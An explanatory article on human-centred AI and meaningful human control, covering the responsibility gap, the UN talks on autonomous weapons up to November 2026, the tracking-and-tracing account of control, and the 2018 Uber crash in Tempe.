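# Human-centred AI and meaningful human control in religious and secular frameworks

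## What human-centred AI and meaningful human control mean

Human-centred AI is artificial intelligence designed and governed to serve human dignity, rights and wellbeing. Meaningful human control is enough control to guide what a system does and to make some person answerable for it, rather than a merely formal human presence. Governments, churches, humanist associations and philosophers have adopted one of these phrases or a similar one, such as "human oversight". Most of them agree that people should stay in charge of machines that affect lives, but they agree much less about what that requires.

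In a hypothetical example, a clerk in a benefits office reviews claims for housing support. Software has scored each claim and proposed an outcome, and the law requires an official to confirm any proposed refusal. The clerk sees the word "refuse" and a number, and clicks to confirm, spending about four seconds on each claim. When a claimant later asks who turned her down, the office names the clerk. It is difficult to say whether a human made that decision.

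In one sense the answer is plainly yes, because no refusal would have gone out without the click. But the clerk would have clicked on a mistaken refusal just as fast as on a sound one, so in another sense she only delayed the outcome.

### Three terms that differ

Human-centred AI ("human-centric" in official European texts) concerns whom AI should serve. The IT Law Wiki's *Human-centric AI* reproduces a European Union definition under which human values must be central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems. The definition rests on fundamental rights and human dignity, and it extends some consideration to the natural environment and future generations. It does not specify who should operate an AI system, so software that promptly paid every valid claim without a clerk's involvement might meet it fairly well. Conversely, an officer who fully understands a weapon and uses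 it to massacre prisoners has control of the weapon, but that use is not human-centred.

Human oversight is the activity of monitoring an AI system while being able to interpret what it does, override it or stop it. The overseer typically also has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review logs of students' exchanges with an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions that are relevant to the clerk. Oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to someone and train that person. The overseer must also be able to intervene, which requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the causal power to take it. The clerk may well have a "grant" button, but she lacks the understanding because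 she has not read the file.

Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system rarer or less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the system fails. Catching individual errors is harder. The most demanding form is correcting wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

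Meaningful human control is a standard that an office's oversight can fail to meet. The phrase comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 began circulating it in 2013. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) quotes an early statement of the idea by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who argued that "a human simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer", without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The clerk pressing a button is a civilian case of the same problem.

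The adjective "meaningful" is openly normative. Abbink and colleagues use it for control that meets the criteria by which existing law attributes duties and responsibility. They add that a legislator may not declare someone to be in control merely to have a person to hold accountable; the person must be in control by some criterion independent of that wish. A statute that called the clerk "the decision-maker" would therefore not settle whether she is in control.

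### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a decision. A person in the loop approves each decision, like the driver of a car that will not change lanes until she confirms. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system runs without her. For example, a safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and stops one when something looks wrong. People in command decide whether and how anyone uses the system. A city council is in command when it lets software issue parking permits but forbids its use on housing claims.

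Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the spatial metaphor hides what matters, and they redefine the first two roles in terms of cause and effect. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect without her contribution, whereas with a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default, but she can prevent or change them. An influential scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places the two roles at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless she vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between these levels. If the human falls asleep, for example, no decisions take effect at level five, but all of them do at level six.

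On this account the clerk is in the loop, because a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when necessary, so that the risks from the AI fall substantially. A clerk who only rubber-stamps decisions does not meet that definition. An office might therefore improve its oversight by taking people out of the loop. Suppose a colleague of the clerk's approves nothing, but has the time to read fifty refused files a week and the power to suspend the software. This colleague may protect claimants better than the clerk does. But unless refusals wait for her review, she corrects only the system's future behaviour, after claimants have already received their refusal letters.

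Sources define oversight differently. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list all three arrangements as ways to achieve it, whereas Baum and Laux confine it to people on the loop. They accept that one person can be both in the loop and on the loop, but they consider this a hazard because someone who must act for the process to continue can lose the distance needed to criticise it.

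This loss can take the form of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. The clerk shows automation bias if the software reports a missing payslip, she can see the payslip on her screen, and she confirms the refusal anyway because the system is usually right. If she never opened the file because her quota allows four seconds a case, the problem is different. She had no chance to form a doubt, so training her to be more sceptical would not help.

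A person overseeing an AI system may also depend on it for the information needed to check it. Baum and Laux ask whether the human could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending can still compare it with her own knowledge of the case. A surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue only through an augmented-reality overlay has no other way to check them. If the office shows its clerk only the software's summary, she is closer to the surgeon's position than the judge's, and more time would not help her check the summary.

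### The responsibility gap

If the clerk did not really decide, perhaps nobody did. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) is the classic argument that learning machines create such gaps.

Matthias starts from the principle that it is just to hold someone responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the particular facts, could freely form a decision and had suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the device will do, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to her. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Responsibility decreases as control does. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth through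 a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society collectively bears the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines make that exception common, because they change the rules they act on while in use. For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own parameters after installation. Inspecting such a system helps little, since a programmer can read explicit rules but can only infer what a neural network has learned by observing its behaviour. The mistake is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error in use has to make errors. Matthias grants that a manufacturer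 who failed to warn buyers might be responsible for that failure, but he treats this as separate from who is responsible for the particular mishap.

Matthias rejects the remedy of having a person check the output. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. In other cases, the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or works too fast for her to check. His last premise is that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work. So people must either blame someone unjustly or face a responsibility gap, until moral practice and legislation can deal with it.

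The argument relies heavily on that last premise. Matthias says that leaving such tasks undone does not seem acceptable to most citizens, but he offers no evidence about what citizens think. The premise is plausible for planetary exploration, but it is far from obvious for a benefits office, whose staff could read the files themselves.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from a similar gap but reaches the opposite practical conclusion. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons for the bombing, though none that could justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he asks who that could be in this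 case.

Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for its wrongful attacks unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices its makers could neither predict nor control. He compares the programmers to parents whose children have left their care. The commanding officer seems a more plausible candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer is blamed for choices she did not control. Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to be real enough that, if it turned out to be innocent, those who punished it would owe it recompense. Sparrow doubts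 that any machine will ever meet this condition.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them but too little moral understanding to be held responsible for what they do. He expects the same to be true of robot weapons for the foreseeable future, and concludes that anyone who uses them wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame. His argument depends on weapons becoming more autonomous than those of 2007, which he accepted were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

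Sparrow thought that having a human approve each attack would close the gap in the short to medium term. He did not expect this to last, because a weapon that waits for its operator will be at a disadvantage against one that does not, and because an enemy can attack the communications link between weapon and operator. He also saw a weakness in approval itself. A fighter pilot may decide to fire based on a display in which an AI system has turned radar data into icons for friends and foes. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether anyone can fairly blame the pilot, even though the pilot made the final decision. Much the same is true of the clerk and her score.

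The one difference between her case and Matthias's lift is that the benefits office can name someone as responsible, though it may be the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight. It creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

### What control is for

People who demand human control do not always say what they want it to achieve. It could serve at least four purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may do nothing for another.

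The most familiar aim of human control is better decisions. A human who can step in acts as what Abbink and colleagues call a fail-safe, and we can test whether she succeeds by counting errors with and without her. If better decisions were the only aim, the case for control would depend entirely on that count. Abbink and colleagues themselves warn against overrating human control, and point out that a self-driving car does not get drunk. If a claims system wrongly refused fewer claims when it ran unattended, a concern for good decisions would be a reason to move the clerk who oversees it to other work.

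A second aim of human control is to ensure that someone answers for the decision. Abbink and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Amoroso and Tamburrini, call human control an "accountability attractor". Even a very accurate system will sometimes do harm, and someone must still answer for it. That person must have had a fair chance to prevent the harm, but institutions tend to hold whoever was nearest accountable. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when it did not brake in time and its operator did not intervene. According to Abbink and colleagues, the court found only the operator liable, although the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. It is therefore doubtful that everyone responsible was held accountable.

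Another aim is respect for the person affected, which can remain a concern even if the system never makes a mistake. Sparrow holds that killing an enemy without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats him like vermin, and that his relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. By the same reasoning, a benefits claimant is owed a person's attention and reasons, even when the refusal is correct. This aim is the hardest to test and the most open to dispute. In later work, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, contends that the same is true of widely accepted weapons. A similar reply can be made about civilian decisions, since a bored official who rubber-stamps a refusal may show the claimant no more respect than software does.

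Finally, control may mean collective power over technology. Abbink and colleagues connect meaningful human control with resistance to technological determinism, the doctrine that technology is the main force shaping social life and that individuals can do little to change it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* similarly calls for people to steer AI towards their own values rather than simply accept control by algorithms they cannot see. A clerk cannot supply this kind of control, however careful she is, because it depends on who chose to bring the software into the office, whether the public had a say, and whether anyone can still withdraw it, which are questions about people in command.

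These aims can conflict. If the clerk has twenty minutes for each case, the full file and real power to say no, she may decide better, be fairly held responsible for her decisions and give each claimant a proper hearing. Even then, the public would have no say over the system if a minister bought it without debate. Or a parliament might vote, after long public argument, to let software refuse claims without a clerk. Citizens would then have exercised control over the technology, but nobody would have read the claimants' files.

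## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator chooses the targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

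Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Many states want a further protocol on autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block one.

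### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that the promise meant little until the government explained what it counted as control. It proposed that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack, so a general's control over a whole campaign would not be enough.

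In a memorandum to diplomats that November, the group named three elements of meaningful human control. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a specific object is being treated as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Under these criteria, the benefits clerk performs the positive action but lacks the information. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. Diplomats were still arguing over "predictable" and "reliable" ten years later.

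The United States never accepted the phrase "meaningful human control". Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation, and that automation can sometimes help carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control would.

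The wording that came to dominate the drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", looks like a compromise. It combines the American term "judgement" with the "control" that treaty supporters wanted, and lets the amount required vary with the situation. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may have only seconds to react but no civilians nearby, while a unit attacking in a town has far more to check. The phrase also left open when people must exercise control. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, covers a May 2025 consultation at which the chair asked whether it allowed indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target. The United States has nonetheless consistently opposed both phrases as fixed formulas, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

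The compromise term, "context-appropriate", obliges a commander to match control to the situation but does not set the minimum amount of control that "meaningful" implies. Campaigners have kept the older phrase. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told delegates in March 2026 that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and that a key component of such control is the user's functional understanding of the weapon.

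### The draft of 18 December 2025

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked through successive versions of a "rolling text". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which had to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology integrated so that together they can identify, select and engage a target while no operator intervenes in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to damage objects. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that the word "identify" was contentious at the September 2025 session. Each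 verb can narrow the category, because a weapon must be able to perform all three tasks to belong to it.

Most of the draft's prohibitions restate international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. States may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. They also may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians, or use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances. This last prohibition matters most for control, because it can apply even to a weapon that works as its makers intended, if its user does not understand the surroundings. States also may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law, although they may keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

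The draft treats context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary for compliance with the law, and lists five measures by which states "should" ensure it. None of the five requires a person to approve each target. A general requirement to do so would be hard to reconcile with the draft's characterisation, which covers weapons that can attack without such approval. The human is therefore in command, and perhaps on the loop, but need not be in the loop. Control has to come from what people decide before launch and from any power they keep to stop the weapon afterwards.

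### A loitering munition under the five measures

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In some versions, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. Suppose a battalion has a version that can find and attack targets by itself. The commander wants to destroy mobile air-defence radars in a valley, and his staff load a description of the radar vehicle into the munition.

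The first measure is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. The commander must judge whether it is lawful to attack radars in this valley, and what harm to expect at the farms along the road. But he makes this judgement beforehand and about a type of target, so if a family shelters beside one of the radars twenty minutes after launch, nobody has weighed their lives against the value of that strike.

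The draft also calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. For example, a commander might allow attacks only on one kind of vehicle, within a few square kilometres, for thirty minutes. A single munition can strike only once, so the limit on numbers matters mainly if the commander launches a swarm. The time limit matters more, because a quiet valley is unlikely to change much in thirty minutes, but a column of refugees could arrive over six hours.

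If the munition has found no radar after twenty minutes, the measure on mission parameters forbids its software to widen the search to any lorry with an antenna unless a human intervenes. The measure covers only changes that "significantly" modify the parameters. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes objections to that word at a consultation in January 2026. The battalion's staff might consider a slightly larger search area insignificant even though it would matter to the people who live there.

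The munition must also allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself, so a munition without any radio link could comply by destroying itself when its battery ran low. This would keep a live warhead from lying in a field, but someone who noticed the family still couldn't call off the attack.

The last measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The radar vehicle is clearly one, and soldiers on foot are presumably not objects. A bus is harder to classify. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships,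 and it reads the December clause as doing so.

Even if the commander follows all five measures, he may not have the control that Article 36 asked for, depending on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the launch, he largely has that control, because he knew the area, took a positive action and can answer for the result. But if the attack is the munition's dive, nobody started it by a positive action, and the commander did not know why the munition chose that vehicle. The December draft permits a weapon to carry out several engagements autonomously, so it does not require a human action for each strike.

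### What changed in September 2026

The group's last session ended in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, after the chair proposed on Friday evening to stop the clock. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the result as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), some governments, including Russia and the United States, pressed for changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

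The Washington Post gave a similar account three weeks later, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays the Post's report, describes nearly 15 hours of revision on the final day, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of fundamental last-minute changes. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records what several delegations said the adopted report includes and lacks.

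| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Adopted report, as delegations and observers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Covers systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | Remains, in terms of what a system "is capable of" |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Absent |
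| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References absent |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Explicit prohibition | Brazil says that the text falls short of recognising this prohibition |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | No significant change without human intervention | France lists limits on such changes among the missing elements |
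| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Words absent | Words absent, after appearing in the draft of July 2026 |

The last row makes it less clear what the group lost. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version contains none of those words. They were in the July 2026 draft, and in August the ICRC urged states to keep them. The December draft addressed some of the same concerns by requiring that users can anticipate a weapon's effects and that tests establish its capabilities and limitations. According to the chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

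However, the deleted words would have added something. Engineers can test whether a munition behaves reliably before an army buys it, but a commander can anticipate its effects only for a particular place and time. Traceability matters after the strike. If the munition mistakes a tractor for a radar vehicle and hits it, investigators may be unable to tell a design fault from a careless order without some record of how it classified the tractor.

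The Post also reports that a provision on human review of targets identified by AI was removed. IANS describes the provision as covering military targets in general, whereas Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relays the Post's report, limits it to "certain" targets. The narrower version is more plausible, since requiring a person to check every target would put a human back in the loop. The December draft contains no explicit provision of this kind. The closest is its requirement that a human in the chain of command assess the legal obligations.

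The new word order in the phrase "control and human judgement" may change its meaning, because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to link "human" to both words. A government could now argue that an automatic cut-off provides the control and the commander's order provides the judgement. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the adopted report as affirming that compliance with the law requires both human control and human judgement.

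It is also unclear how much of the five measures survived. Brazil saw the report as containing a baseline of measures for putting control and judgement into effect, but Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply them. The restriction to military objects was gone by August, when the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The limit on changes to mission parameters may have lasted longer. On 4 September, before the final session, Turkey recorded its understanding of a paragraph about autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised.

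The characterisation fared better, and the United States praised it as an agreement that had long eluded the group. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that it depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers' purpose. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the characterisation applies. On this reading, it covers the commander's munition, which can search the valley for any radar vehicle, but would seem not to cover a munition that can only pursue three such vehicles picked out by the battalion's staff.

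### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It called human control important for ensuring compliance, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control. It also claimed, without giving an example, that autonomous weapons have large humanitarian advantages.

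Turkey took a similar position on 4 September. It understood the references to control and human judgement as neither setting a standard beyond existing law nor requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" in the text as reflecting only obligations that a state already had. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Turkey joined the consensus but opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

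The United States was more positive about the report. It welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance, and asked for a multi-year mandate for experts to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. However, both the United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement in November, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

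Turkey's point about constant control barely separates the two camps, because the December draft did not require constant control either. The commander could have followed all five of its measures without watching the munition after launch. The camps disagree more deeply about who decides how much control is enough. Russia would let the battalion's own government decide whether the munition may search for thirty minutes or six hours. Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law.

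The ICRC argues that the law needs new rules. It thinks autonomous weapons aimed at people would create a significant risk of unlawful attacks in almost any realistic combat, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and a weapon triggered by a person's presence could hardly meet that standard. The ICRC therefore proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as the restriction to objects that are military by nature. These proposals would remove the cases in which the ICRC thinks a judgement made before launch is most likely to be wrong, without requiring a human to approve each strike.

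The Holy See and various church campaigns have also called for binding rules. Singapore shares this goal but doubts the timing. It told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. This is a serious problem for treaty supporters because major military powers are among the states that object to binding rules. New Zealand argued for going ahead, saying that a binding instrument would set common obligations and provide a durable framework.

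Even if states agreed on common obligations, they would still need a way to check compliance. Under the December draft, states should review their own weapons, may exchange their practices and must have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. The draft gives outsiders no right to inspect. If another government suspected that the commander had set no time limit, it could ask to see the mission parameters, but the draft would not oblige his army to show them.

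### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and by early September Human Rights Watch counted 76. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

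Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). The parties did not agree to negotiations. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

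The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiating an instrument the month before.

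The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group could only formulate elements of a possible instrument. But until states adopt binding rules, the commander's obligations remain those of existing law. As long as the parties work by consensus, the states that kept the words "predictable" and "reliable" out of the September report can also keep them out of the instrument.

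## Tracking and tracing, the leading philosophical account

The Geneva delegations argued over what to call human control without a shared theory of what it consists of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), both philosophers at Delft University of Technology, made the most influential attempt to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. They wrote these as requirements on a whole system of people and machines so that engineers could design for them. Their idea of control comes from a much older debate about free will.

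### Guidance control

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for an act if genes, upbringing and brain chemistry caused it. Compatibilists answer that an act can have such causes and still be under a person's control. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a compatibilist account of what they called guidance control. A person has guidance control over an act if the mechanism that led to it (her process of deciding) responds to reasons and is her own.

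A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could safely rescue. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He does not control his staying in, because even a very strong reason would not get him to go out. A neighbour who stays in to watch television controls his staying in if a strong enough reason would make him go out.

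The second requirement, ownership, rules out cases such as brainwashing, where a person may respond to reasons through a process that someone else has planted in her. She makes a process her own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knowingly chose to rely on it.

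Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to autonomous systems. They treat such a system as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a person's thinking can extend into her tools. Compatibilism suits this extension because it does not base responsibility on a special power that only humans have. Handing a decision to a machine therefore does not automatically end anyone's responsibility for it.

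### The two conditions

Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software and devices separate people from the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since it cannot act on a reason to spare children if it cannot detect whether children are present.

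The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. When play resumes, he does win. Her belief is true and she has good grounds, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick concludes that she does not know Federer won, because her belief does not track the facts.

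Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its accuracy was therefore weak evidence of tracking, which also depends on how the classifier would respond to different backgrounds.

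The tracing condition concerns people's understanding. It must be possible to trace what a system does to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who helps to design it or interacts with it. That person must meet two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of how the system affects the world and the role she occupies.

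The tracing condition requires the same person to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it. Suppose a system's programmers know its limits but assume that its users will answer for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then satisfies the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

Moral philosophers already used "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible for her actions when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would be driving. In the Delft account, responsibility can also trace from one person to another. An airline pilot normally defers to a collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, so he has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he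 could not have found a fault, responsibility for it may trace back to an engineer or inspector. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

These conditions explain why pressing a button may not amount to control. The benefits clerk's office refuses claims whether or not the payslip is in the file. The system therefore does not track a fact that matters, and her click does not correct this. No one can trace the refusals to her understanding either, because she does not know what the software overlooks. Her manager might satisfy the tracing condition if he had tested the software and accepted that claimants could blame him for its errors. But tracking would still fail until the system took account of the payslips.

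A system without a live operator can satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians might remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. A driverless shuttle on a fenced track, for example, does not need to recognise pedestrians because the fence keeps them out. If the engineer in charge knows the shuttle's limits and accepts that she will answer for them, the shuttle can meet both conditions with nobody watching it. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon might be under meaningful human control, although the two philosophers doubted that commanders in 2018 understood such weapons well enough.

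### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 100 metres away.

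The software followed her position until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that it first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Investigators quoted by Streetsblog SF (2019) explained that she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the software had not been designed to account for jaywalkers. The wolf classifier made a similar mistake. The software relied on a crosswalk to identify a pedestrian, although a person in the road is a reason to brake wherever she crosses.

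The tracking condition applies to the whole system, so an alert operator could have made up for the software's failure. Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene, because it ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash. But she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. Streetsblog SF reports that the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about four metres of travel at that speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Because neither the software nor the operator responded to the pedestrian in time, the system failed the tracking condition.

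It is harder to say whether the system satisfied the tracing condition. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the automated system as factors in the crash. She presumably also could have understood that people would blame her if she stopped watching the road. On a lenient reading, that is enough to satisfy the condition, and her responsibility traces back to her decision to look at the phone, much as the drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink.

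However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also ask designers to find out whether people are in practice able and motivated to do their assigned tasks. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in vigilance that can set in when people supervise a machine. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. The company had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. On a stricter reading, the system may have failed the tracing condition too, because it is doubtful that anyone in charge properly understood how the car and its operator would behave together.

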